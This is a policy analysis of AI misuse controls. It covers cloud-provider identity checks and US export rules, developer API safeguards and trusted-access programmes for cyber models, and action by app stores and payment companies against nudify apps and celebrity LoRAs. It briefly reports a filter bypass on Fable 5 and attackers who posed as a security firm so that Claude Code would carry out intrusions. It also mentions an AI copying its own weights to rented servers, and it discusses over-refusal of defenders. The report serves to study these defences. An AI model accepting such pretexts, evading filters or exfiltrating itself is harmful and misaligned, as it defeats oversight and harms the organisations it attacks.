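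### From the 2024 proposal to the 2026 rule

The US government's first concern was foreign hackers. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud services, and President Biden's 2023 order added a duty to report foreigners who trained large AI models. The Department of Commerce (2024) included both in a rule proposed on 29 January 2024. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run a customer identification programme, and the department could have restricted access for particular people or countries. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers training large models that could help with cyberattacks, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

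Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, this proposal covered every foreign customer, however small, but excluded American developers. It required providers to collect these customers' names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. Heim and colleagues noted that it gave nobody explicit authority to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might cause harm later.

A proposed rule is not binding until the department issues a final version, which it had not done by January 2025. That month, Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the AI reporting duty. A separate order, which Trump himself issued in 2021, had called for the identity checks.

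The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export law to rented computing power, letting the Commerce Department restrict foreign adversaries' use of AI chips through the cloud. The bill had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and it will lapse unless Congress enacts it before the session ends in early January 2027.

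The administration acted without waiting for the bill. On 19 November, a rule from the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that will give companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to a large amount of computing power. The same applies to companies whose parent is based in one of those countries. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

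The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the agency's measure of chip speed. That equals about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 percent utilisation, as in the earlier example, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore applies to customers who use far less computing power than frontier developers. Because the threshold is based on computing capacity rather than the size of a training run, the rule covers running models as well as training them.

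The rule also makes chip suppliers supervise the data centres they supply. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the agency expects a supplier to keep records of the checks a foreign data centre has made on its own customers, including who owns those customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a data centre's refusal to answer as a warning sign for the supplier. Under WilmerHale's stricter reading, a refusal creates a presumption that the supplier knows of a violation.

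Courts may have to decide whether the agency had the authority to issue the rule. WilmerHale notes that the agency had previously advised that export regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act as though it needed a new statute. The agency now calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". It also claims that its rules have prohibited rentals to Chinese companies since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly mocks. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models raised the related question of whether using a hosted model from abroad is an export.

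Congress could still settle the matter in the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of 1 December, lawmakers were circulating several chip measures to attach to the bill. One of them, a revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. The Republican Speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions, but the text was not final.

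### Shell companies, foreign data centres and private clusters

A customer who expects to be refused can set up a new company with a harmless name. Rules on beneficial owners are meant to prevent this. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* counted as a beneficial owner anyone who owned at least 25 percent of a customer or exercised substantial control over it. But five partners with 20 percent each would all fall below the ownership threshold, so the provider would have to find out who actually controlled the company. Egan and Heim think government investigators could look into some frontier customers directly, because there are so few of them.

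Renting abroad was an easier way around the controls. As the US tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top chip importers, according to the National Law Review's article on the November rule, and new data centres there supplied computing power to Chinese customers. The new rule covers American chips wherever they are, which a duty on US cloud companies could not do. It adds together the capacity of data centres that share their workloads, but not that of separate ones, so a Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators and stay below the limit at every one. This would suit running a model better than training a very large one.

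A company that owns its chips has no outside provider to check it. Biden's order therefore required the owners of very large clusters to report them, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have put duties on cluster operators. The federal threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example. A private cluster of 32,000 chips could have trained a model using 10^26 operations in 90 days without reaching that threshold. For a cluster of that size, the chip supplier may be the only outside company able to ask questions.

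### Megaspeed

Cloud providers can themselves come under suspicion. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that was a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling. According to reports in *The New York Times* summarised by Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and in late 2025 the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

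On 29 October 2026 the newspaper reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. A listing is an administrative decision and does not prove the smuggling allegations.

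If they are true, checks by a cloud provider on its own customers could not have helped, because the provider itself would have been breaking the rules. Nvidia was the company that could have asked where the chips were and who was using them, but it stood to lose a large customer if the answers were bad. The November rule requires suppliers to ask such questions. Nvidia has since said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, which could expose smuggling but would not show who rents chips that stay where they should be.

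The case also suggests that officials lacked more than information, since they suspected Megaspeed for about a year before they restricted its supplies. They could take just as long to act on a cloud provider's report about a suspicious customer, and the customer might finish training its model in 90 days.

### Why training thresholds miss most misuse

A threshold of 10^26 operations identifies companies that train frontier models, but misusing a finished model takes a minute fraction of that computing power. A fraudster might download an open-weight model, rent one chip and have the model write 100,000 letters. A model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion operations for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A letter of 500 tokens takes about 10^14 operations and the whole batch about 10^19, one ten-millionth of the threshold. At the speed assumed earlier, the chip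 would finish in seven hours. Running a model is often less efficient than training one, but even at a tenth of that speed the fraudster would need the chip for only three days.

The cloud provider would see a short rental of one chip, like those of many lawful customers. Finding out that the customer was running a model rather than training one would not help it identify the fraudster, because a company that uses a model to write honest letters also runs one. If the fraudster used a hosted model instead, he would not be the cloud provider's customer.

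Egan and Heim acknowledge these limits. Their scheme does not cover running finished models, and they note that some smaller, specialised models already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. They think lowering the threshold to catch all of these would produce too much information to be useful and burden the whole industry, so they leave such risks to other safeguards. Heim and colleagues suggest other triggers for models in use, such as the number of people a system serves, its access to the internet or its ability to act with little supervision. But a provider that cannot inspect its customers' work would have to rely on them to report most of these.

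Identity checks on small accounts would do more against misuse than any computing threshold, because the police could find out who held an account after it was used in a crime. This was the attraction of the 2024 proposal's wide scope. Such checks might also obstruct an AI system that tried to rent computers by itself to copy its own weights onto them, since, as Egan and Heim point out, it would have no legal identity to present.

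### Cost and privacy

Egan and Heim expect a scheme for frontier AI to cost far less than complying with rules against financial crime, because it would apply to a few customers of a few very large companies. They cite figures showing that financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on such compliance in the US in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Even a check costing $100,000 would add 0.2 percent to the price of a $50 million training run.

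That reply does not justify a rule that covers every foreign account. The i2Coalition, a trade association, responded to the proposed rule in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). Most of its members are small or medium-sized businesses such as web hosts and data centres, and they would have had to run identification programmes for customers who pay very little. Heim and colleagues, who defend only checks on frontier-scale customers, report that critics thought the broader checks would be ineffective against cyberattacks, harm privacy and make American providers less competitive.

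The government would have to pay for enforcement too. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators were not enforcing them, and reports rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. By 2024 the Treasury unit that enforces these rules had a budget of $229 million. Egan and Heim want a new unit in the Commerce Department to supervise cloud providers, and suggest rewarding employees who report violations.

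In response to privacy concerns, Heim and colleagues argue that providers would mostly rely on information they already hold, and that data protection law is stricter about individuals than about companies. The second point is weakened by Egan and Heim's list, which includes the home addresses and dates of birth of directors and owners. If providers pooled these records, they would also create an attractive target for thieves.

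The high-risk profiles could cause lawful customers more trouble than the paperwork does. One sign of risk that Egan and Heim suggest is that a director or senior manager currently holds a post at a research institution in a country of concern. This would flag a legitimate start-up whose chief scientist still teaches at a Chinese university. Under their scheme, the cloud provider would first report a flagged customer rather than refuse service, but providers might drop such customers anyway, as banks do.

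If the checks became too intrusive, customers could find a provider in another country, and foreign customers could do so more easily than American ones. Egan and Heim therefore want other governments to adopt the same standards, under an international body like the one that coordinates rules against money laundering. They estimate that Europe has about a quarter of the world's data centres, so its participation would matter most after that of the US. The November 2026 rule relies instead on US threats of import restrictions or new licence requirements for chips against countries that tolerate evasion. This may work for as long as those countries' data centres depend on American technology.

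## Model developers: controlling accounts and capabilities through the API

A fraudster who writes letters with a hosted model doesn't rent computing power himself, so no cloud provider will check him. The model's developer receives his requests and payments, and can refuse him access. OpenAI controlled access this way as early as 2020, when it offered its GPT-3 models through an API to users it had approved.

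### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named this way of releasing a model, in which the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model remotely, under conditions. Shevlane starts from the fact that a model file is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. He thinks developers cannot separate good uses from bad by choosing which information to publish, because outsiders end up knowing either too little to run the model or enough to do whatever they like with it. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text, which stopped casual users, but more determined ones could find substitute code online.

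Shevlane compares structured access to ordering custom DNA from a laboratory. The laboratory screens each order, and the customer receives the DNA without controlling the machine that makes it.

He divides a developer's controls into use controls and controls on modification and reproduction. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. A developer can build them into the model, by training it to refuse certain requests, or into its procedures, by vetting customers. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering the model or building a copy that lacks the restrictions. They can still allow some changes, since a developer could review a customer's proposed modification and make it on the developer's own servers.

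Under OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3, customers could use the model to extract keywords from a text but not to produce spam. OpenAI judged other uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case.

### Checks on the account

Some users of Anthropic's Claude models now have to show a government photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask for verification when users try to use certain capabilities, during routine checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. Anthropic does not accept photocopies or digital IDs. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the documents. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return, because they need someone else's documents. However, the checks reveal little about a user's intentions, and a fraudster with a clean record will pass.

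Developers also refuse to serve some countries. They can estimate a user's location from an internet address, phone number or payment card, but users can disguise all three. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China, because those firms could otherwise buy access through foreign subsidiaries. To enforce this rule, Anthropic has to investigate ownership much as a cloud provider would. Nationality is even harder to establish, and when the US order of June 2026 required Anthropic to sort its users by nationality, it had no way to do so at short notice.

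Rate limits cap how many requests an account can make. If a developer allowed each account 1,000 requests a day, a fraudster with one account would need 100 days to produce 100,000 letters, but with 100 accounts he would need only one day. Rate limits therefore work best alongside identity checks. Rate limits also slow rivals who want to train a copy of the model on its answers, which Shevlane counts as a form of model stealing. They do little against someone who needs a single dangerous answer.

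Monitoring can reveal misuse that no single request would show, such as a long series of questions about one company's network. To look for it, the developer has to keep customers' requests for a while. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for its most capable cybersecurity model, gives the default as 30 days. For business customers whose contracts provide that Anthropic stores nothing, the company is preparing a system that would run automated checks on data held in their own infrastructure.

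If the developer finds a violation, it can warn the user, suspend the account or close it. A banned user may open another account or buy one from a reseller, so closing accounts often only delays misuse.

### Filters and withheld capabilities

A developer can also block a request without restricting the account. *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with a former chief security officer of Facebook, describes how Anthropic did this with its Fable 5 model. A classifier reads each prompt first and cuts the connection if the request looks malicious. The classifier is a much simpler program than the model, which should make it harder to trick. Anthropic also trained Fable 5 to refuse offensive hacking work. A developer can put a similar classifier on the model's answers.

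Determined users can get past such filters. Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, tested the filter on Fable 5 and found ways around it. According to Stamos, Amazon got help with individual software flaws but did not claim to have unlocked the model's ability to search huge programs for hours and write complete attacks. He added that other public models would do the same tasks with no filter to bypass. A bypass therefore matters most when it gives users a capability they cannot get elsewhere.

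The developer also has to choose what happens when the filter flags a question. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a service that passes many flagged questions about cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model instead of cutting the connection, so a lawful user gets a weaker answer rather than none. Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6 percent for Fable and 75.3 percent for Mythos. The loss would be much greater for someone whose job consists of the blocked tasks.

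Developers can also give customers the results of a capability without letting them direct the model. Claude Security, which finds flaws in a customer's own code, has run on Mythos since August 2026. It returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs, and the customer cannot ask it for anything else. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model and can try to steer it.

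### Who gets Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the first Mythos model to a group of large technology and security companies instead of releasing it publicly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company feared an increase in large AI-driven cyberattacks. The arrangement, called Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers had equally capable models. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported nearly 50 initial partners and another 150 invited organisations in more than 15 countries, including power and water companies.

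Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June and kept Mythos 5 for selected users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) illustrates the withheld capabilities with a test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) for a known weakness in the core of Windows. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised to extend Mythos-class capabilities to many more organisations for particular defensive tasks.

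Since October, security workers have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the required evidence. For the lowest level, individuals prove their identity and describe their work, and organisations also give a business registration number. For the middle level, a company that does penetration testing (attacking other firms' systems with permission to test their defences) needs further evidence, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm without these can offer a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent client reference. The highest level is for teams that test systems such as power grids or the networks banks use to transfer money. Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

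At every level, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage, among other things. It aims to decide on applications for the lowest level within two days and for the middle level within two weeks, and sets no target for the highest. A refused applicant can apply again after seven days. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

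An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, explains why the company might refuse an organisation. Anthropic considers, among other things, the laws of the country where the organisation operates and the risk that somebody could compel the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police forces. In making these decisions, a private company judges foreign governments as much as its customers.

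### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra, after safety tests showed critical hacking abilities. Meanwhile, the company offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of an existing model.

The public can now use GPT-6 Astra with what OpenAI calls standard safeguards. An ordinary customer can have it review code or repair flaws, but it may refuse more advanced security work. Approval for Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, reduces refusals on some models but usually not on Astra. An organisation that wants fewer refusals on Astra usually needs Daybreak Red. Even with Red, it needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model.

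| Programme and tier | Who can apply | What they get | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysis of malicious software, response to attacks, checking of flaws | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations testing critical systems, up to 25 users each | The highest-risk authorised tests | Anthropic, with the US government |
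| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals on some models; GPT-6 Astra usually unchanged | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra; GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval | OpenAI |

OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A contract or purchase does not guarantee approval. The company can also change these terms. OpenAI says an earlier version of the rules limited reduced refusals on Astra to Daybreak Red customers. It later extended them to Blue users in organisations that already had Red approval.

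OpenAI gave an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the US and British governments' testing institutes so they could evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. But evaluating a model does not give an institute any say over who can use it.

Verification can establish that a security firm exists and does the work it claims to do, but it cannot show that every employee is honest or prevent a thief from stealing a login. OpenAI and Anthropic try to limit these risks with technical requirements. OpenAI requires individuals to sign in with a physical security key. Anthropic requires organisations to replace the credentials their software uses at least every seven days and will stop accepting long-lived credentials for its lowest tier on 15 December. Both companies prohibit customers from reselling access.

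### Why most alarms are wrong

Suppose a developer has one million users, of whom 100 are misusing its model. The developer's monitoring software detects 90 percent of misusers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of lawful users.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 misusers | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 lawful users | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

The software is right about 90 of the roughly 1,090 people it flags:

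90 ÷ 1,090 ≈ 8 percent

Cloud providers face the same difficulty when they search for a few large training runs among many ordinary jobs. If the developer suspended every flagged account automatically, it would cut off 11 lawful customers for each misuser. For half the flagged accounts to belong to misusers, the software would need a false-alarm rate of 0.009 percent, or about one lawful user in 11,000. If it wrongly flagged a different 0.1 percent of lawful users every month, about 12,000 of them would lose their accounts in a year.

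The developer could have employees check each flag before suspending an account. At 15 minutes per account, 1,090 checks would take one person about seven weeks. If the reviewers confirmed 90 percent of the misusers and wrongly confirmed 5 percent of the others, the developer would suspend 81 misusers and 50 lawful users. This is much fairer, but a misuser may do a lot of damage while the account waits for review. The developer could reduce the harm by blocking suspicious requests immediately and deciding about the account later.

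Screening works better on a smaller group. If the hypothetical developer checked only the 20,000 customers who wanted one advanced capability, and all 100 misusers were among them, the same software would wrongly flag about 20 people and 82 percent of its flags would be correct. This is a good argument for trusted-access programmes. However, the 0.1 percent false-positive rate might not hold for such a group, because security professionals do many of the same things as criminals. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Helton criticises Anthropic's vetting and compares it to how banks establish what is normal for a customer and look for departures. A penetration tester's normal work looks malicious. Axios reported that many defenders were experiencing high refusal rates on frontier models.

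Anthropic publishes some figures on its mistakes. In the first half of 2025, it banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and reversed 1,000 bans, about 3 percent of those appealed. The proportion stayed near 3 percent in the second half, with 1,700 reversals from 52,000 appeals. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, almost 11 percent of those appealed.

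The increase does not necessarily mean that misuse grew sixteenfold in a year, because the bans also cover other breaches of Anthropic's terms, including use from unsupported countries, and one person may open many accounts. Software probably closed most of the 11.4 million accounts. If staff had spent 15 minutes on each, Anthropic would have needed nearly 3,000 full-time reviewers for those six months.

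The number of successful appeals is a poor guide to the number of wrong bans. In 2025 there was about one appeal for every 20 bans. At that rate, only 50 of the 1,000 lawful users in the example would appeal, though innocent people are probably more likely to appeal than guilty ones. If the unappealed bans in 2026 had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic would have closed about 1.2 million accounts by mistake. The true figure could be much lower. An outside auditor would need to review a random sample of all bans, appealed or not, to estimate it.

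An appeal is also less useful to users who don't know what they are accused of. Developers have reason to be vague, since a detailed explanation would help misusers avoid detection next time. Developers could give the evidence to an independent reviewer and only a summary to the user. For a business that depends on the model, a quick decision may matter more than a full explanation.

### What developers report finding

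Anthropic's best-known case involved a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had detected suspicious activity in mid-September. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people intervening only at a few important decisions.

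Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The controls came too late in the small number of cases where the group had succeeded. In such investigations, closing the first suspicious account limits what it can be used for, but may warn the attackers before the developer has found their other accounts.

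The attackers, GTG-1002, told the model that they worked for a legitimate security firm running defensive tests. A trusted-access programme would have required proof, but only for capabilities reserved for verified users, and the attackers used a product available to ordinary customers.

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threaten to publish it unless they paid. Here too the company banned the accounts after the damage was done and built new detection tools. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. It found that most were using AI to speed up familiar methods and were not gaining new abilities.

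Regional limits have also failed on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. It said commercial resellers had supplied some of the access.

All this evidence comes from the developers, who choose which cases to publish. They also hold the account records, so outsiders can rarely check their estimates of how much the AI did or who was behind an attack. They have an interest in appearing vigilant, and perhaps also in making their models seem powerful. Stamos thinks Anthropic contributed to its own difficulties in June by presenting Mythos as far beyond every other model. The reports also omit misuse that nobody detected. They show that monitoring catches some serious offenders, but legislators cannot use them to estimate the share it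 catches, which largely determines whether a duty to monitor is worth imposing.

### Windsurf and equal treatment

A developer can cut off a competitor's access as easily as a criminal's. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, describes the case of Windsurf, a start-up whose coding assistant used a version of Claude by default. In May 2025, reporters learned that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Anthropic, which sold its own coding agent, gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to Claude models. A spokesperson said that Anthropic was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships", and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some frustrated users left Windsurf for its competitors. OpenAI's purchase never went through.

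According to Ramzanali and Rajan, Anthropic restricted xAI's use of Claude through the coding tool Cursor in January 2026. xAI, a rival developer, was a customer of Cursor, which was itself Anthropic's customer. Such a targeted restriction would be valuable against a criminal using a model through an app, because it doesn't affect the app's other users.

Like Ramzanali and Wheeler, Ramzanali and Rajan want to ban unjust discrimination by model developers. Their ban would apply only between "similarly situated" customers and cover the developer's own applications and those it has invested in. Developers could still sell different levels of service at different prices. They point out that English courts have applied a comparable duty to innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century. They also cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88 percent of business spending on model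 APIs in 2025. The European Union already prohibits some large platforms from favouring their own products. But Ramzanali and Wheeler note that the European Commission recently decided not to extend those rules to generative AI.

Some people reply that competition makes such a rule unnecessary, because a customer that loses access to one model can soon use another just as good. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that even a few months' lead can do lasting harm to the companies shut out. Their argument is strongest for capabilities that only one developer offers, which are also the ones the developer has most reason to restrict for safety.

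A duty of equal treatment can coexist with a duty to refuse dangerous customers if the law specifies which differences between customers justify different treatment. Ramzanali and Rajan would make exceptions for unlawful activity, for the AI efforts of adversarial nations, and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks. Under such a rule, Anthropic could refuse a penetration-testing firm that had no proof of its clients' consent, as long as it also refused other firms without such proof. The rule would have barred Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf for the reasons it gave.

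Restrictions meant to prevent copying are harder to assess. A rival with access to a model can collect its answers and train a competing model on them, possibly without the original safeguards. If Anthropic had said it was cutting off Windsurf to prevent this, a regulator would have had to decide whether Anthropic was protecting the public or its market. Evidence of unusual bulk requests would support a safety reason, but a competitor's impending ownership of Windsurf would not by itself.

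Trusted-access programmes raise a similar problem because the developers also sell security products. Anthropic sells Claude Security and decides which other firms may use Mythos for their clients. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak customers from building it into their own products and selects the firms that may do so through a separate partner programme. Such restrictions have a good safety rationale, since a carelessly designed product could give everyone the withheld capability. But a security firm that is turned down may be competing with the company that refused it. Criteria such as OpenAI's interest in strengthening the cybersecurity "ecosystem" are too vague for the firm to show that it deserved the same treatment as a successful applicant.

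A law would also have to settle what happens during a dispute between the developer and a customer. If the developer had to prove the danger before refusing anyone, a criminal could keep using the model in the meantime. A customer required to prove that the developer had a commercial motive would need records that only the developer has. One workable compromise would let the developer suspend a customer immediately for suspected misuse but require it to justify the decision to a regulator within days. Ending service for any other reason would require much longer notice than Windsurf received.

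Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers. He replied that publishing the weights would let each person use a model freely but give nobody a say in how others use it. Governments, rather than developers, could set the rules for access, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also suggested a central service that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who could use which capabilities. This service would have no product of its own to protect. But it would have to be very careful about refusals, because a customer it wrongly rejected could lose access to every model it hosted.

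## App stores, model-hosting sites and payment companies

A person banned by a model's developer can switch to another AI tool, but first has to find it, install it and often pay for it. Search engines, app stores, model-hosting sites and payment companies control those steps. They rarely see what a user asks a model to do, so they usually act against a whole app, file or website.

Campaigners, regulators and journalists have pressed app stores, model-hosting sites and payment companies to act against tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Some of these tools are "nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. According to *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026), nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported since 2023 that students used such tools on classmates.

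| Company | What usually triggers action | What it stops | What remains reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | A breach of store rules, often reported by outsiders; a legal notice | New installations from that store | Installed copies, the tool's website, similar apps |
| Model-hosting site | A breach of site rules, a complaint, pressure from payment companies | Downloads from that site | Downloaded copies, copies on other sites |
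| Payment company | Its own rules for merchants, campaigns, new laws | Card payments to the whole site | The site itself, free features, cryptocurrency payments |
| Search engine | A request from the person depicted, a court order, its own policy | Appearance in its results | The page itself, links from forums, other search engines |

### Nudify apps in the Apple and Google stores

Apple's and Google's app stores both prohibit nudify apps, and Google's ban explicitly includes apps that claim to undress people as a joke. For *Broken Promises* (January 2026), the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project searched both stores for terms such as "nudify" and "undress". It tested dozens of the top results and dozens more apps from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC. The researchers uploaded AI-generated pictures of fictional women and asked each app to undress them or to put a clothed woman's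 face on a nude body. They used only free features, and where an app had none, they looked at the templates it advertised.

They found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, or 64 different apps, since 38 were in both. An analytics firm put their combined downloads at 705 million and their revenue at $117 million, of which the stores take up to 30 percent. The apps were image generators and face-swap tools with many innocent uses, and some were included for putting women in bikinis, so the download figure greatly overstates the number of people making fake nudes.

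After the group and CNBC contacted the companies, Apple said it had removed 28 apps, and Google removed 31. The rules were already in place, but the stores acted on these apps only when outsiders gave them a list.

Three months later, the Tech Transparency Project searched for such apps in Apple's and Google's stores, using seven terms and newly created accounts, and tested the first ten results for each term. Its report, *Dangerous by Design*, found that 18 of 46 apps in Apple's store and 20 of 49 in Google's could undress women or show them scantily clad. In three of the Apple searches, the top result was an advertisement for a nudify app. Apple's autocomplete suggestions led to nine nudify apps and Google's to two. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

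The threat of removal can also lead a developer to fix an app. When the group retested three of the apps from January (DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart), none of them produced nudes any more, though all three still produced bikini pictures. Fixing such an app is better than removing it for people who use it to edit holiday photos.

An app store cannot change the model behind an app. Uncensored AI, an app in Apple's store, sent users' pictures to xAI's model Grok, which returned extreme images. The app's developer said he had not known Grok could produce them, and tightened the app's settings. Grok's own app had refused the same kind of request. xAI could have blocked these images for every app that used its model, while Apple could act only on the apps it knew about.

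Apple and Google could test apps before approving them to find more of those that make sexual images of people without their consent. In a working paper reported on by the news site Indicator, researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps by hand. They found that 109 could make such images and another 16 refused only some attempts.

### Downloadable models of real people

A user with a suitable computer does not need an app. Stable Diffusion and Flux are open-weight image models, and anyone can adapt them to depict a particular person by adding a small file called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The file adjusts the model's output without changing its original weights. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found guides and model descriptions claiming that 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory were enough to make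 a LoRA.

Hawkins and colleagues studied Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. They collected public data on all the models that creators had tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439 by the end of 2024, with 14.9 million downloads. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they relied on labels to judge what the models were for. About 14.5 percent had the tag "sexy", but only 0.2 percent had "nude". Creators had reason to avoid explicit tags because the site prohibited sexual depictions of real people.

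In another part of the study, researchers labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand, after excluding rarely used ones. About 2,080 were for depicting identifiable people, 96 percent of them women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these variants and Hugging Face, a general site for AI models, hosted 197. Hugging Face's rules prohibited content published without the consent of the people represented. Civitai's rules covered the images on display but did not clearly prohibit models that could make sexual images, so a creator could advertise such a model with non-sexual sample images.

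The 197 models on Hugging Face show that written rules are not enough. Civitai did better when it checked uploads. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for sexual images of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed for photorealistic depictions of minors. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites demand proof of consent before hosting a model of a real person, and ban creators who repeatedly break the rules. Bans alone might not achieve much, since even the most active creator had uploaded less than 3 percent of the celebrity models (975).

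### Civitai loses its card payments

Payment companies forced Civitai to change its rules. The site sold users a currency called Buzz to spend on generating images. According to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, an article from the news site 404 Media, Civitai first tried to satisfy its payment provider by banning some kinds of adult content and restricting depictions of real people. The provider cut it off anyway. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that card payments would stop on 23 May 2025 and that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs the site.

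Civitai then banned all models designed to depict real people. It called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", but also cited new laws in the US and Europe. President Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent, that same month. The payment companies set the deadline, but they may not have been the only reason for the ban.

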